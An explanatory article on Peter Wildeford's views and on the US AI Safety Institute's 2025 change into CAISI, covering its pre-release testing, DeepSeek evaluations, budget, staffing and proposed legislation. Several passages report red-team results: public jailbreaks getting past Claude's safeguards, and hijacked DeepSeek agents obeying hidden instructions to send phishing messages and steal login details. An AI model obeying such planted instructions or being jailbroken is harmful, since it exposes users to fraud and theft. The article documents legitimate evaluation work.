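# Peter Wildeford on the US AI Safety Institute and its 2025 change into CAISI

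## The institute, its new name and Peter Wildeford

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who works on AI policy in Washington, argues that the US government needs its own ability to test the most advanced AI systems for national security risks. He thinks AI is so important, and so poorly understood by officials, that the government needs technical staff who can follow the technology and anticipate where it is heading. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the US Commerce Department, is responsible for this testing. It was called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) until June 2025.

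### Who Wildeford is

Before working in policy, Wildeford was a data scientist in healthcare, finance and logistics, according to *Peter Wildeford*, an older staff biography from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). He co-founded Rethink Priorities, a research group that looks for high-impact ways to improve the world, and then IAPS, a policy research nonprofit. At IAPS he was first Chief Strategy Officer and, by July 2025, Chief Advisory Executive. In an online profile from those years, he explained his work by saying that AI is moving quickly and "we need to help the government keep up".

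He has since changed jobs. His mentor profile at MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety research, lists him as Head of Policy at the AI Policy Network and IAPS as a past position. The Future of Life Institute introduced him the same way on its podcast in April 2026. The AI Policy Institute, which has the same founder as the network, calls it "an advocacy and lobbying non-profit". Readers may want to consider his employer's lobbying for AI legislation when weighing his recent statements.

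Wildeford ranks among the top 20 forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people assign probabilities to future events and build a public record of how often they were right.

Wildeford's own statements are easy to confuse with those of IAPS. In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which assigns many tasks to CAISI. In *The Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan*, IAPS staff listed CAISI-led testing among the IAPS priorities that had made it into the plan. In a comment quoted on the same page, Wildeford welcomes the plan's "essential steps to secure AI systems" and asks for careful implementation, but he does not mention CAISI. He also does not mention it in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, his February 2026 newsletter on a contract dispute between the Pentagon and the AI developer Anthropic. In that newsletter he asks Congress for reliability standards and incident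 reporting for military AI.

### A testing office inside a measurement agency

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. The administration put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency.

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, explained the choice of NIST in June 2024 slides included in a NIST presentation, *AI Innovation Lab* (Tabassi, 2024). She wrote that NIST was the country's "premier measurement institute" and already had a record on AI. She cited the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that NIST had issued in January 2023 for organisations that build or use AI. The choice makes sense because whether a model could help someone attack a power grid is partly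 a measurement question, and the methods for answering it were still immature.

Kelly planned for the institute to test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) directly, looking first at abilities that could threaten national security, and to share its findings with the developers. It would also do research in areas such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and write guidance on testing, "safety and security mitigations" and detecting synthetic content. She had staff from AI companies, universities and government, offices in San Francisco and Washington, and the support of a consortium of more than 280 outside organisations.

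The institute had no regulatory power, so it could not license a model, fine a company or delay a release, and its renaming as CAISI did not change that. A reporter found in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026) that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. Ball and Frazier go further in *Kicking the Tires* (2026), arguing that the administration as a whole lacks the authority to make developers submit their frontier models for vetting. What CAISI can test therefore depends on what developers agree to hand over.

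### How a test before release works

On August 29, 2024, the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, the first of their kind between the US government and the industry. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after release. The institute needed the early access for pre-deployment evaluations, which test a model before its public release. The institute and the companies would also study together how to evaluate and reduce risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, in cooperation with the UK AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025.

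Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that both agreements were memorandums of understanding, which are not legally binding. The arrangement has lasted anyway, and CAISI added Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft in May 2026, according to AEI's *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn’t Ready*.

In an early example of this process, Anthropic gave the American and British institutes access for a limited period in the autumn of 2024 to an upgraded version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it released on October 22. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms the joint test, though each institute ran its own tests and the two then compared findings. This was the first time they had shared results from parallel testing of a model, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint'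 test results* (2024).

In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe the work in this order:

1. Staff ran early versions of the tests on a practice set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for anything in the set-up that had held the model back.
2. They adjusted the prompts and the software environment to fix what they had found.
3. They ran the full set of tests.
4. They reviewed the results and wrote them up, correcting a few remaining bugs on the way.

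The first two steps matter because a model can fail a test for a trivial reason, and the testers would then report it as less capable than it is. The testers had only a short time to learn how to get the most out of a model, while real users have months.

For many of the tasks, the testers ran the model as an agent. Their software sent it a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything the model had done so far. The model wrote its reasoning and proposed an action. The software carried out the action on an isolated virtual computer and included the result in the next prompt. This repeated until the model finished the task or ran out of steps.

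The tests covered biology, cyberattack skills, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. They did not cover chemistry, although chemical weapons are now on CAISI's list of risks.

The American testers assessed the model's biology skills with questions from LAB-Bench, a public collection of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical research tasks. Without tools, the model scored well below human experts in every category they tried except reading tables in research papers. But with access to bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British institute did not publish its biology findings.

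The US institute tested the model's cyber skills on 40 public hacking challenges. The model solved 13 (32.5%) and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). The institutes reported their uncertainty as a standard error, which is the spread of the scores across tasks divided by the square root of the number of tasks. For 13 successes out of 40, that is about seven percentage points, so a gap of one challenge is too small to show a real difference between the models. The UK institute used 47 challenges, including 32 it had developed privately. The model solved 36% of the "apprentice" level challenges, compared with 29% for the best comparison model.

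The model's results in AI development were stronger. In one American test, it had to make other machine learning models better or faster, on a scale where 0% meant no improvement and 100% meant the most that humans had achieved. It averaged 57%, and the best comparison model averaged 48%. On the British software engineering tasks, its lead was small, 66% to 64%. The testers had tuned their agents to Anthropic's models, so small leads over OpenAI's models are hard to interpret.

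Testers at both institutes tried to get past the safeguards with jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. In most cases, publicly known jailbreaks were enough for the US testers to get past the safeguards they tested, and the British testers routinely got through too. Both institutes noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other AI systems.

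As the last step, US AISI and UK AISI gave Anthropic their findings before the release, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Anthropic still decided whether to release the model, and the public saw the findings only on November 19, four weeks after it came out. The institutes warned readers not to take the results as a sign that the model was or was not safe to release. They had tested a narrow set of abilities for a short time and had spent much less on each task than a human expert would cost, so the model might have done better with a bigger budget.

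### Lutnick's statement of June 3, 2025

The institute had survived the threat of mass layoffs in February 2025, which Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported. By late May there was a plan to rename it, at first with a name that kept the word "safety". Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that an early draft of the press release gave the office largely the same responsibilities as before.

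Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the institute's new name, CAISI, on June 3, 2025. *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) calls the new center "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its title. Its opening paragraphs present the change as a way for the department to use its expertise to understand fast-developing AI systems, American or foreign, and to find vulnerabilities and threats in them.

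Lutnick himself said that for far too long, "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of ...", and that innovators would no longer be limited by "these standards". He gave no example of either. He said CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" in commercial AI while making sure that the systems stay secure by national security standards.

The center was to be the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. Its six tasks appear below, next to what NIST and Kelly had published about the institute in 2024.

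| Task in the June 2025 statement | Compared with 2024 |
|---|---|
| Develop guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems; help industry write voluntary standards | Kept, with "security" where Kelly had "safety and security" |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators; lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security | Kept; the focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" is new wording |
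| Assess the abilities of US and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition | US models kept; the rest added |
| Look for security vulnerabilities and malign foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems, including backdoors | Added |
| Coordinate with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies on evaluations | Not in Kelly's outline |
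| Represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology; work for US dominance of international AI standards | International role kept, with a new purpose |

The fifth row needs some caution because Kelly's slides were a short outline, and a task missing from them was not necessarily new to the office. The sixth row is clearer. In 2024 Kelly described an international network of safety institutes that would exchange research, share guidance and align their tests, and she planned to host a meeting of its members in San Francisco. In his text, Lutnick mentions neither the network nor the British partner, and he treats foreign governments as possible sources of unwelcome regulation.

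At the end of the announcement, Lutnick confirmed that CAISI would stay within NIST and work with other parts of the Commerce Department, including the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. In slides for an advisory committee that month, NIST (2025) summarized the announcement by covering only the new name, CAISI's role as industry's contact point and its place within NIST, and left out the remark about censorship. The House Science Committee (2026) later wrote that Lutnick had restructured the institute and its responsibilities.

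In the June statement, "safety" appears only as part of the old name. The statement omits "trustworthy" and "responsibly", both of which were in the August 2024 announcement. It also omits interpretability research, synthetic content and giving developers feedback on how to make their models safer. "Innovation" was already in the old texts. Kelly had argued in her slides that safety builds trust, that trust leads people to adopt AI, and that adoption speeds up innovation. The 2024 agreements promised access to new models before their release, whereas Lutnick's statement provides for voluntary agreements and evaluations without specifying whether testing should happen before or after release.

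## Should the government test frontier models itself?

Wildeford thinks the government should test frontier models itself. He has commented on this only briefly, and IAPS made the longer argument as an organisation while he worked there. The argument rests on three premises: officials know about threats that companies cannot see, a company's report on its own model is not enough, and the government has to build its expertise before a crisis.

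### The case for testing in government

A developer can test whether its model gives useful answers about making a pathogen. But it usually doesn't know which pathogens a hostile group is working on, or where that group is stuck, because governments keep such information secret. Testers who do know can concentrate on the steps that matter most. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for involving the intelligence agencies in evaluations because classified information "may materially influence whether a model is safe to release". The right-leaning America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues that only the federal government can fully assess AI systems for abilities relevant to national security. Statements by Wildeford on classified information are hard to find.

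This argument supports testing somewhere in government more than it supports testing at CAISI, which leads only unclassified evaluations. IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), a submission to the White House science office, proposed dividing the classified work among several agencies. The National Security Agency would write the cyber tests and the National Nuclear Security Administration the nuclear ones. A center at NIST would develop the chemical and biological tests with the health and homeland security departments.

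Officials also want to know how good foreign models are. American developers are poor judges because they compete with the companies that make them. But Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so a private group can test them about as easily as CAISI can.

Wildeford himself commented on company reporting in a 2025 TechCrunch story about experts who thought Google's report on its latest model lacked key safety details. IAPS's *Google’s latest AI model report lacks key safety details, experts say* links his criticism to wider concerns about how companies disclose AI risks. A developer that reports on its own model chooses which tests to run, which results to publish and when to publish them. If a test is missing, readers can't tell whether the company skipped it or withheld a result it disliked.

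Companies sometimes publish bad news about themselves, and IAPS relied on two such admissions from early 2025. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic saw a substantial probability that its next model would need stricter safeguards. But neither company had to tell the government this in a form officials could check. The premise is a good reason to want an independent tester, though that tester could be private.

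The last premise is that the government needs to prepare in advance. IAPS urged it to develop its evaluation systems "before they are needed", so that it could respond quickly when the technology changed. IAPS also wanted the White House to set up a council that could convene experts at short notice to assess a sudden AI threat. Such a council would need people who already understood the models.

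Wildeford made a related point in May 2026, when he joked that deep learning was hitting a wall, "the wall being our ability to measure AI capabilities". *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the remark next to the result that prompted the discussion. METR, an evaluation group, had tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that March. It estimated that the model could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, because METR had few tasks hard enough to find the model's limit. Evaluators need time to write harder tasks, so an office that starts writing them only when a worrying model arrives will start late. On the other hand, METR is a private group, and Anthropic had given it early access.

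The administration's record partly supports the timing argument. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's order that companies share safety test results before releasing new models. By May 2026 officials were considering a government review of new models, and Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to Mythos. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

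### What IAPS asked for in March 2025

IAPS sent its submission on March 14, 2025, when the future of US AISI was uncertain. IAPS's *Shaping America's AI Future* names Wildeford as one of nine contributors, so the proposals belong to the organisation and he may not have held every one of them. IAPS wanted a "US AI Center of Excellence" inside NIST that would:

- advance the science of measuring and evaluating AI, for both government and companies
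- carry out technical evaluations with AI developers
- develop standards and guidance, including ways to assure that a system is secure and reliable
- advise other federal agencies and coordinate with them
- work with developers, standards bodies and the AI institutes of other countries

IAPS was open to the government restructuring, moving or replacing US AISI, as long as one office became the "center of gravity" for this work. It asked for specialised capabilities "rather than headcount", in areas where it thought the government was better placed than the market: national security, fundamental research and standards. A small team of specialists would fit that description, but it would have a lot to do, because IAPS wanted NIST's evaluation standards to cover deception by models, collusion between AI agents and the automation of AI research, as well as cyberattacks and weapons.

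IAPS wanted people outside government to test models too. It asked NIST to help companies open their systems to outside testers, for example with rules that protect good-faith researchers from liability. Wildeford's comment on the AI Action Plan, as quoted by IAPS, similarly included praise for steps to build "government and private-sector capacity for responsible AI adoption".

### Kratsios's objection

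In July 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that NIST should return to measurement and standards and leave evaluations to industry.

There is a good case for that division of labour. Once NIST works out a reliable way to measure an ability, every developer and auditor can use it, whereas a test of one model goes out of date when the next model appears. An agency with few AI experts may do more good by having them improve the methods than by having them test individual models. Private testers also already exist. In a June 2026 letter about CAISI, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) noted that leading labs consistently work with benchmarking groups to evaluate their models and look for vulnerabilities.

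Government testing could also become a licensing requirement in practice, because developers might hesitate to release a model while officials were still examining it, even if no law required them to wait. The administration tried to rule this out in its 2026 executive order on voluntary testing. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* quotes the clause, under which nothing in that section of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

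But "industry" could mean the developers or independent private assessors. Wildeford's complaint about Google applies to the developers. Somebody would have to create and pay for the independent assessors, who would have very few clients. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that, with so few, a government-run assessment could be faster than a private system built from scratch. It also warns that a required test is effective only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. Third Way is open to both approaches and lists CAISI and a new kind of licensed private auditor among the strongest options.

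The administration did not follow Kratsios's advice consistently. The AI Action Plan, published the same month, directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. Carvao writes in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington* that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models.

### Dean Ball's argument for keeping the institute

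Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, was a critic of Biden's AI policy but defended the institute in early 2025. In *On the US AI Safety Institute*, he complains that the Biden administration stretched "AI safety" to cover everything from biased algorithms to human extinction, which made the subject needlessly partisan. He thinks many people in Washington unfairly blamed the institute for this. Its staff mostly worried about catastrophic risks, and Ball knew of nothing it had published that he would call "woke", a criticism he directed at NIST instead.

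Ball thinks assessing the risk of engineered diseases or large cyberattacks is clearly a job for government. He cites the same OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures as IAPS and says anyone who calls these dangers science fiction has to explain why both companies are wrong or lying. He also thought DeepSeek was on track to openly release potentially catastrophic models before the end of 2025, and wanted someone in government to be thinking about it.

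Ball supported keeping the institute for practical reasons, and he wanted to increase its funding. It already had talented staff and testing agreements with developers, and it had no regulatory powers, which removed most of his worries about a government agency in this role. He saw no point in closing it, since officials would then have to rebuild the same capability elsewhere.

Ball's longer-term plan is closer to Kratsios's. Ball imagines a hospital's technology chief who wants to buy an AI system for updating health records. The regulator tells the hospital to do a good job but can't say what that means, because nobody has a way to measure it. The institute could publish free tools and guidelines for building tests of real work tasks, and private organisations could then develop tests for each industry. So Ball and Kratsios could agree on much of NIST's work. They disagree about whether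 the government should also examine frontier models for catastrophic risks, and on that question Ball sides with Wildeford.

### What CAISI learned about DeepSeek

CAISI's first big published evaluation under its new name was of Chinese models. Its staff compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. They used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on September 30, 2025, gives these main results:

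| What CAISI measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | The best US model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best |
| Cost, across 13 performance benchmarks | One US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance |
| Agent hijacking (hidden instructions that divert an agent from its task) | Agents using R1-0528 were 12 times more likely to obey than US frontier models |
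| Jailbreaking, with one common technique | R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests; US models answered 8% |
| Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading ones |
| Adoption | Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025 |

Lutnick took the report as proof that "American AI dominates", but the security results are more useful than that slogan. A company about to let a DeepSeek agent read its email would want to know that hijacked agents sent phishing messages and stole login details in CAISI's simulations. However, NIST's summary doesn't give the rates behind the "12 times more likely" figure. The 8% figure also doesn't show that American safeguards are strong in general, since British and American testers had got past Claude's with other jailbreaks in 2024.

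A well-funded private group could have done nearly all of this. DeepSeek's models were free to download, the American ones were on the market, and the attacks took place on simulated systems. The benchmarks that CAISI built with other agencies are the main exception.

CAISI's later test of DeepSeek V4 Pro makes a stronger case for an outside check. DeepSeek's own figures put the model about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports that it performed more like GPT-5, then eight months old. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Developers can train on public questions, on purpose or by accident, but not on questions they have never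 seen. CAISI had also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

To combine the scores, CAISI borrowed a method from school exams. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds at it half the time. CAISI estimated the models' abilities from test results and put them on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, or about 12.5, so on a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

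Not every result favoured the American side. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American competitor on cost, on five of seven benchmarks.

CAISI estimated that V4 trailed the frontier by about eight months. Epoch AI, a private research group, had already published a similar figure in January 2026. It found that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited that figure in testimony to Congress. CAISI and Epoch AI measured slightly different things, but policymakers did not need a government laboratory to get a rough idea of China's position.

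### Security flaws at OpenAI and Anthropic

CAISI's work with American developers is harder to replace, and also harder to judge. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (September 2025) reported that the center, working with UK AISI, had helped OpenAI and Anthropic find security issues in their advanced systems. Both companies made improvements as a result. NIST described the flaws only in general terms and referred readers to the companies' blog posts for details, so the public had to rely on the companies' accounts of government testing.

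The fixes show that government testers can find problems a developer has missed. Private security researchers might have found them too, since they also probe AI systems and developers can give them the same access. Government testers have a clearer advantage when they can use secret intelligence or alert other agencies to a flaw.

The British institute has been more visible than CAISI in this work. In July 2026 Transformer found that OpenAI's report on its 5.6 model and Anthropic's report on Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities discovered by UK AISI and none by CAISI. CAISI may have given the companies findings that they did not publish. But on the public evidence, the British institute, which has close links to Britain's cyber and intelligence agencies, is the better example of what Wildeford wants.

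Most of CAISI's 40-odd evaluations are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it found dangers that a private tester would have missed. They may not learn much more soon, because CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

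## Budget, staff and legal footing

Wildeford doesn't seem to have said publicly how much money or how many staff the office should have. When IAPS collected staff reactions to the AI Action Plan in July 2025, his two comments were about AI's economic promise and the smuggling of AI chips into China. His colleagues Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien wrote about CAISI. They counted 17 mentions of it in the plan, which they found exciting because the office's survival had been uncertain until about six weeks earlier. But they warned that CAISI would need adequate resources to carry out its tasks under the plan, and that Congress had not established the office in law.

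### The layoff scare of February 2025

On President Trump's first day back in office, the government's personnel agency sent out a memo suggesting that agencies consider firing employees on probation, who are much easier to fire than other staff. Federal probation usually covers the first year in a job, and it can start again when someone changes agency or becomes a manager. US AISI had existed only since November 2023, so virtually everyone there was still on probation, as Ball pointed out in Hyperdimensional. Firing all probationary employees could therefore have emptied the institute.

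On February 19, 2025, Axios' *Scoop* reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people. Meyer's (2025) *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* put the agency's workforce at roughly 3,400, so the cuts would be about 15% of it. The 497 included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of the CHIPS programme, which subsidises American semiconductor factories. Axios gave no separate number for US AISI but described it as "gutted". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* reported only that the institute's staff "could also face cuts". MacKenzie's *ARI Opposes Firing of NIST Staff* said the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation expected the institute and the CHIPS programme to lose more than half their people.

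The institute was in a weak position to resist. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, had announced two weeks earlier that she was leaving, and NIST had no permanent director. However, Howard Lutnick had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing and called the agency an "essential hub of knowledge".

In the end, the Commerce Department fired 73 probationary employees at NIST on March 3, about a seventh of the number Axios had reported. According to Axios (2025), 42 of them worked in the CHIPS offices and none were technical staff. Ball confirmed that the threat to US AISI "did not come to fruition".

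It isn't clear what saved the institute. A federal court in California had ruled that the personnel agency couldn't order other agencies to fire people, and the personnel agency had changed its memo to say it wasn't doing so. But the department went ahead with the 73 firings after the ruling, as Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) noted, so the ruling can't be the whole explanation.

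### The budget since 2024

The federal fiscal year runs from October to September and takes the name of the year in which it ends.

| Fiscal year | Money from Congress | Other money |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Up to $10 million | |
| 2025 | Up to $10 million, carried over from 2024 | About $5 million from a loan |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | About $5 million from the same loan |
| 2027 | $27 million requested by the White House | |

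For 2026, lawmakers told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and "up to" $10 million on expanding its AI work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. NIST could therefore give CAISI less than $10 million and still follow its instructions.

The $10 million loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps agencies improve their technology. Spread over two years, it brings CAISI's operating budget to about $15 million.

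The White House's 2027 request for CAISI is $11 million in base funding plus $16 million for faster testing of frontier models, evaluations of Chinese models and studies of AI progress. The money may be hard to get. The House Appropriations Committee approved its spending bill by 32 votes to 28 on May 13, 2026, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). Hill Heat calculates in *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026) that the bill would give NIST around $1 billion, $160 million less than in 2026. Those sums seem to describe NIST's main research account, since the whole agency received $1.85 billion in 2026. NIST would then have to find more money for CAISI from a smaller account.

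### What $84 million would buy

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimated in 2026 that CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the AI Action Plan that relate to preparing for advanced AI. IFP listed the tasks, talked to people at AI evaluation organisations and worked out the staff and computing power each task would take. The biggest item was $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, which is more than CAISI's whole budget.

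Most of the money would go on people. IFP assumed a salary of $195,200, or about $350,000 per employee with benefits and other costs. It added 10% for further overhead, then another 10% of the new total for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. That multiplies the staff bill by 1.1 × 1.18, or about 1.3. On these assumptions, CAISI's present budget pays for

$15 million / ($350,000 × 1.3) ≈ 33 people,

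and $84 million would pay for about 185.

IFP wants a bigger CAISI, and its total assumes the office will take on every task in the plan, although the plan only recommends them. IFP also estimated that a smaller version would cost $26 million, close to what the White House requested for 2027. The smaller office could run basic tests of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, but it would have little time to work with industry or the intelligence agencies. IFP thinks the request is out of date because the White House prepared it before Anthropic released Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5.

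UK AISI's budget is a useful check on the larger estimate. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding, while an Associated Press story carried by ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The ratios differ because Transformer counts the loan and starts from $15 million, while the Associated Press starts from the $10 million that Congress provides. A British budget of $85 million, for example, would be 5.7 times the first figure and 8.5 times the second. Both comparisons therefore put UK AISI's budget close to what IFP recommends for CAISI.

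IFP also says that CAISI would get $850 million a year if the US spent the same share of its government budget on AI testing as Britain does. But testing a model takes about as much work in a large country as in a small one, so the dollar amounts each country spends are a better guide to what CAISI needs.

Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. According to AI Directory, UK AISI says it has over 100 technical staff. If Transformer was also counting technical staff, CAISI would have roughly 30 of them. UK AISI has nearly six times the money and a little over three times the people, so it has more to spend per employee.

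### Hiring, and the loss of Chris Fall

The $195,200 salary in IFP's estimate is the top of the ordinary federal pay scale for Washington. IFP thinks CAISI would have to pay senior researchers more than that to compete with AI companies, and NIST can do so under special hiring rules. CAISI has still attracted some well-known people, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI.

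NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also invites outside experts to apply as guest researchers or to work with CAISI through nonprofits. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist who advised US AISI full-time, recalled in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that Stanford had lent him to the government at no cost. He described the institute's staff as "always very small".

Another IAPS researcher, Cara Labrador, wanted to extend the law on such staff loans to for-profit companies. She argued that "in a crisis, we can't wait months for hiring and clearance". Borrowing staff from AI companies would bring in people who know frontier models well, but it would be awkward for an office that tests those companies' products.

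Even past employment at an AI company can be a problem for a CAISI appointee. In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reports that The Hill attributed the removal to his ties to Anthropic. Only a few companies build frontier models, so excluding people with ties to any of them leaves far fewer qualified candidates.

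Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July. The Commerce Department confirmed his departure on July 20 but gave no reason. The Hill reported that his appointment was always meant to be temporary, so the resignation may not have been a protest. Nobody was ready to take over permanently. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of CAISI. Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

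### Is money the real constraint?

Many people with different politics think CAISI needs more money. Michael Kratsios, who in July 2025 wanted to leave evaluations to industry, later told lawmakers that CAISI would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase its funding. City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, argues that CAISI has the right focus but needs more capacity.

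Transformer argued in July 2026 that money might not be enough, because CAISI also lacks authority and influence. Its main example is the administration's decision to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the technology only days before it went offline, but its results apparently had little effect. The decision came out of a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles. The White House also didn't name CAISI among the agencies developing Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing cyber vulnerabilities.

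IFP sees a stronger link between money and influence. It argues that officials rarely get detailed briefings on AI because the government has too few experts to give them. Many of their questions, such as whether AI systems running on government networks have exploitable flaws, go unanswered because nobody has the resources to investigate. A larger staff could answer more of these questions and give officials more reason to consult CAISI.

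UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, but its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. An office can therefore be influential without being able to give companies orders. UK AISI has both money and connections, so its success supports both sides to some extent but doesn't show which matters more.

Transformer has the stronger case on Mythos, since CAISI had already tested the model and extra staff would not have forced anyone to use the results. IFP's argument is more convincing for routine testing, because an office of about 30 people can examine only a limited number of models, however much officials respect its work. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* similarly describes CAISI as lacking adequate resources and authority.

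### Writing the office into law

Lutnick was able to change US AISI's name and tasks in a single statement because neither was set by law. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants to change that with the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee approved unanimously on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename the office again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032.

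An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year. The amount is lower than the White House's request for 2027. Obernolte called it "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. According to Transformer, a House rule prevents such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million for CAISI. Obernolte also proposed removing a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the office could hire, but withdrew that proposal too. Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee, promised to work on the funding level later.

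Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that under the bill CAISI could do its present work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". The main benefit would be stability, because a future administration could not simply close the office, and people might be more willing to work there. But putting CAISI in law would not fully protect its staff. The CHIPS programme was backed by a law in March 2025 and still lost 42 people. The committee vote is the bill's last reported step. If both chambers don't pass the bill before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to start again.

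Obernolte and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have also drafted the more ambitious Great American AI Act. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, it would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, which would license private auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire one of these auditors for regular audits, but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The bill would also move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The draft lost the support of most Democrats because it would override many state AI laws.

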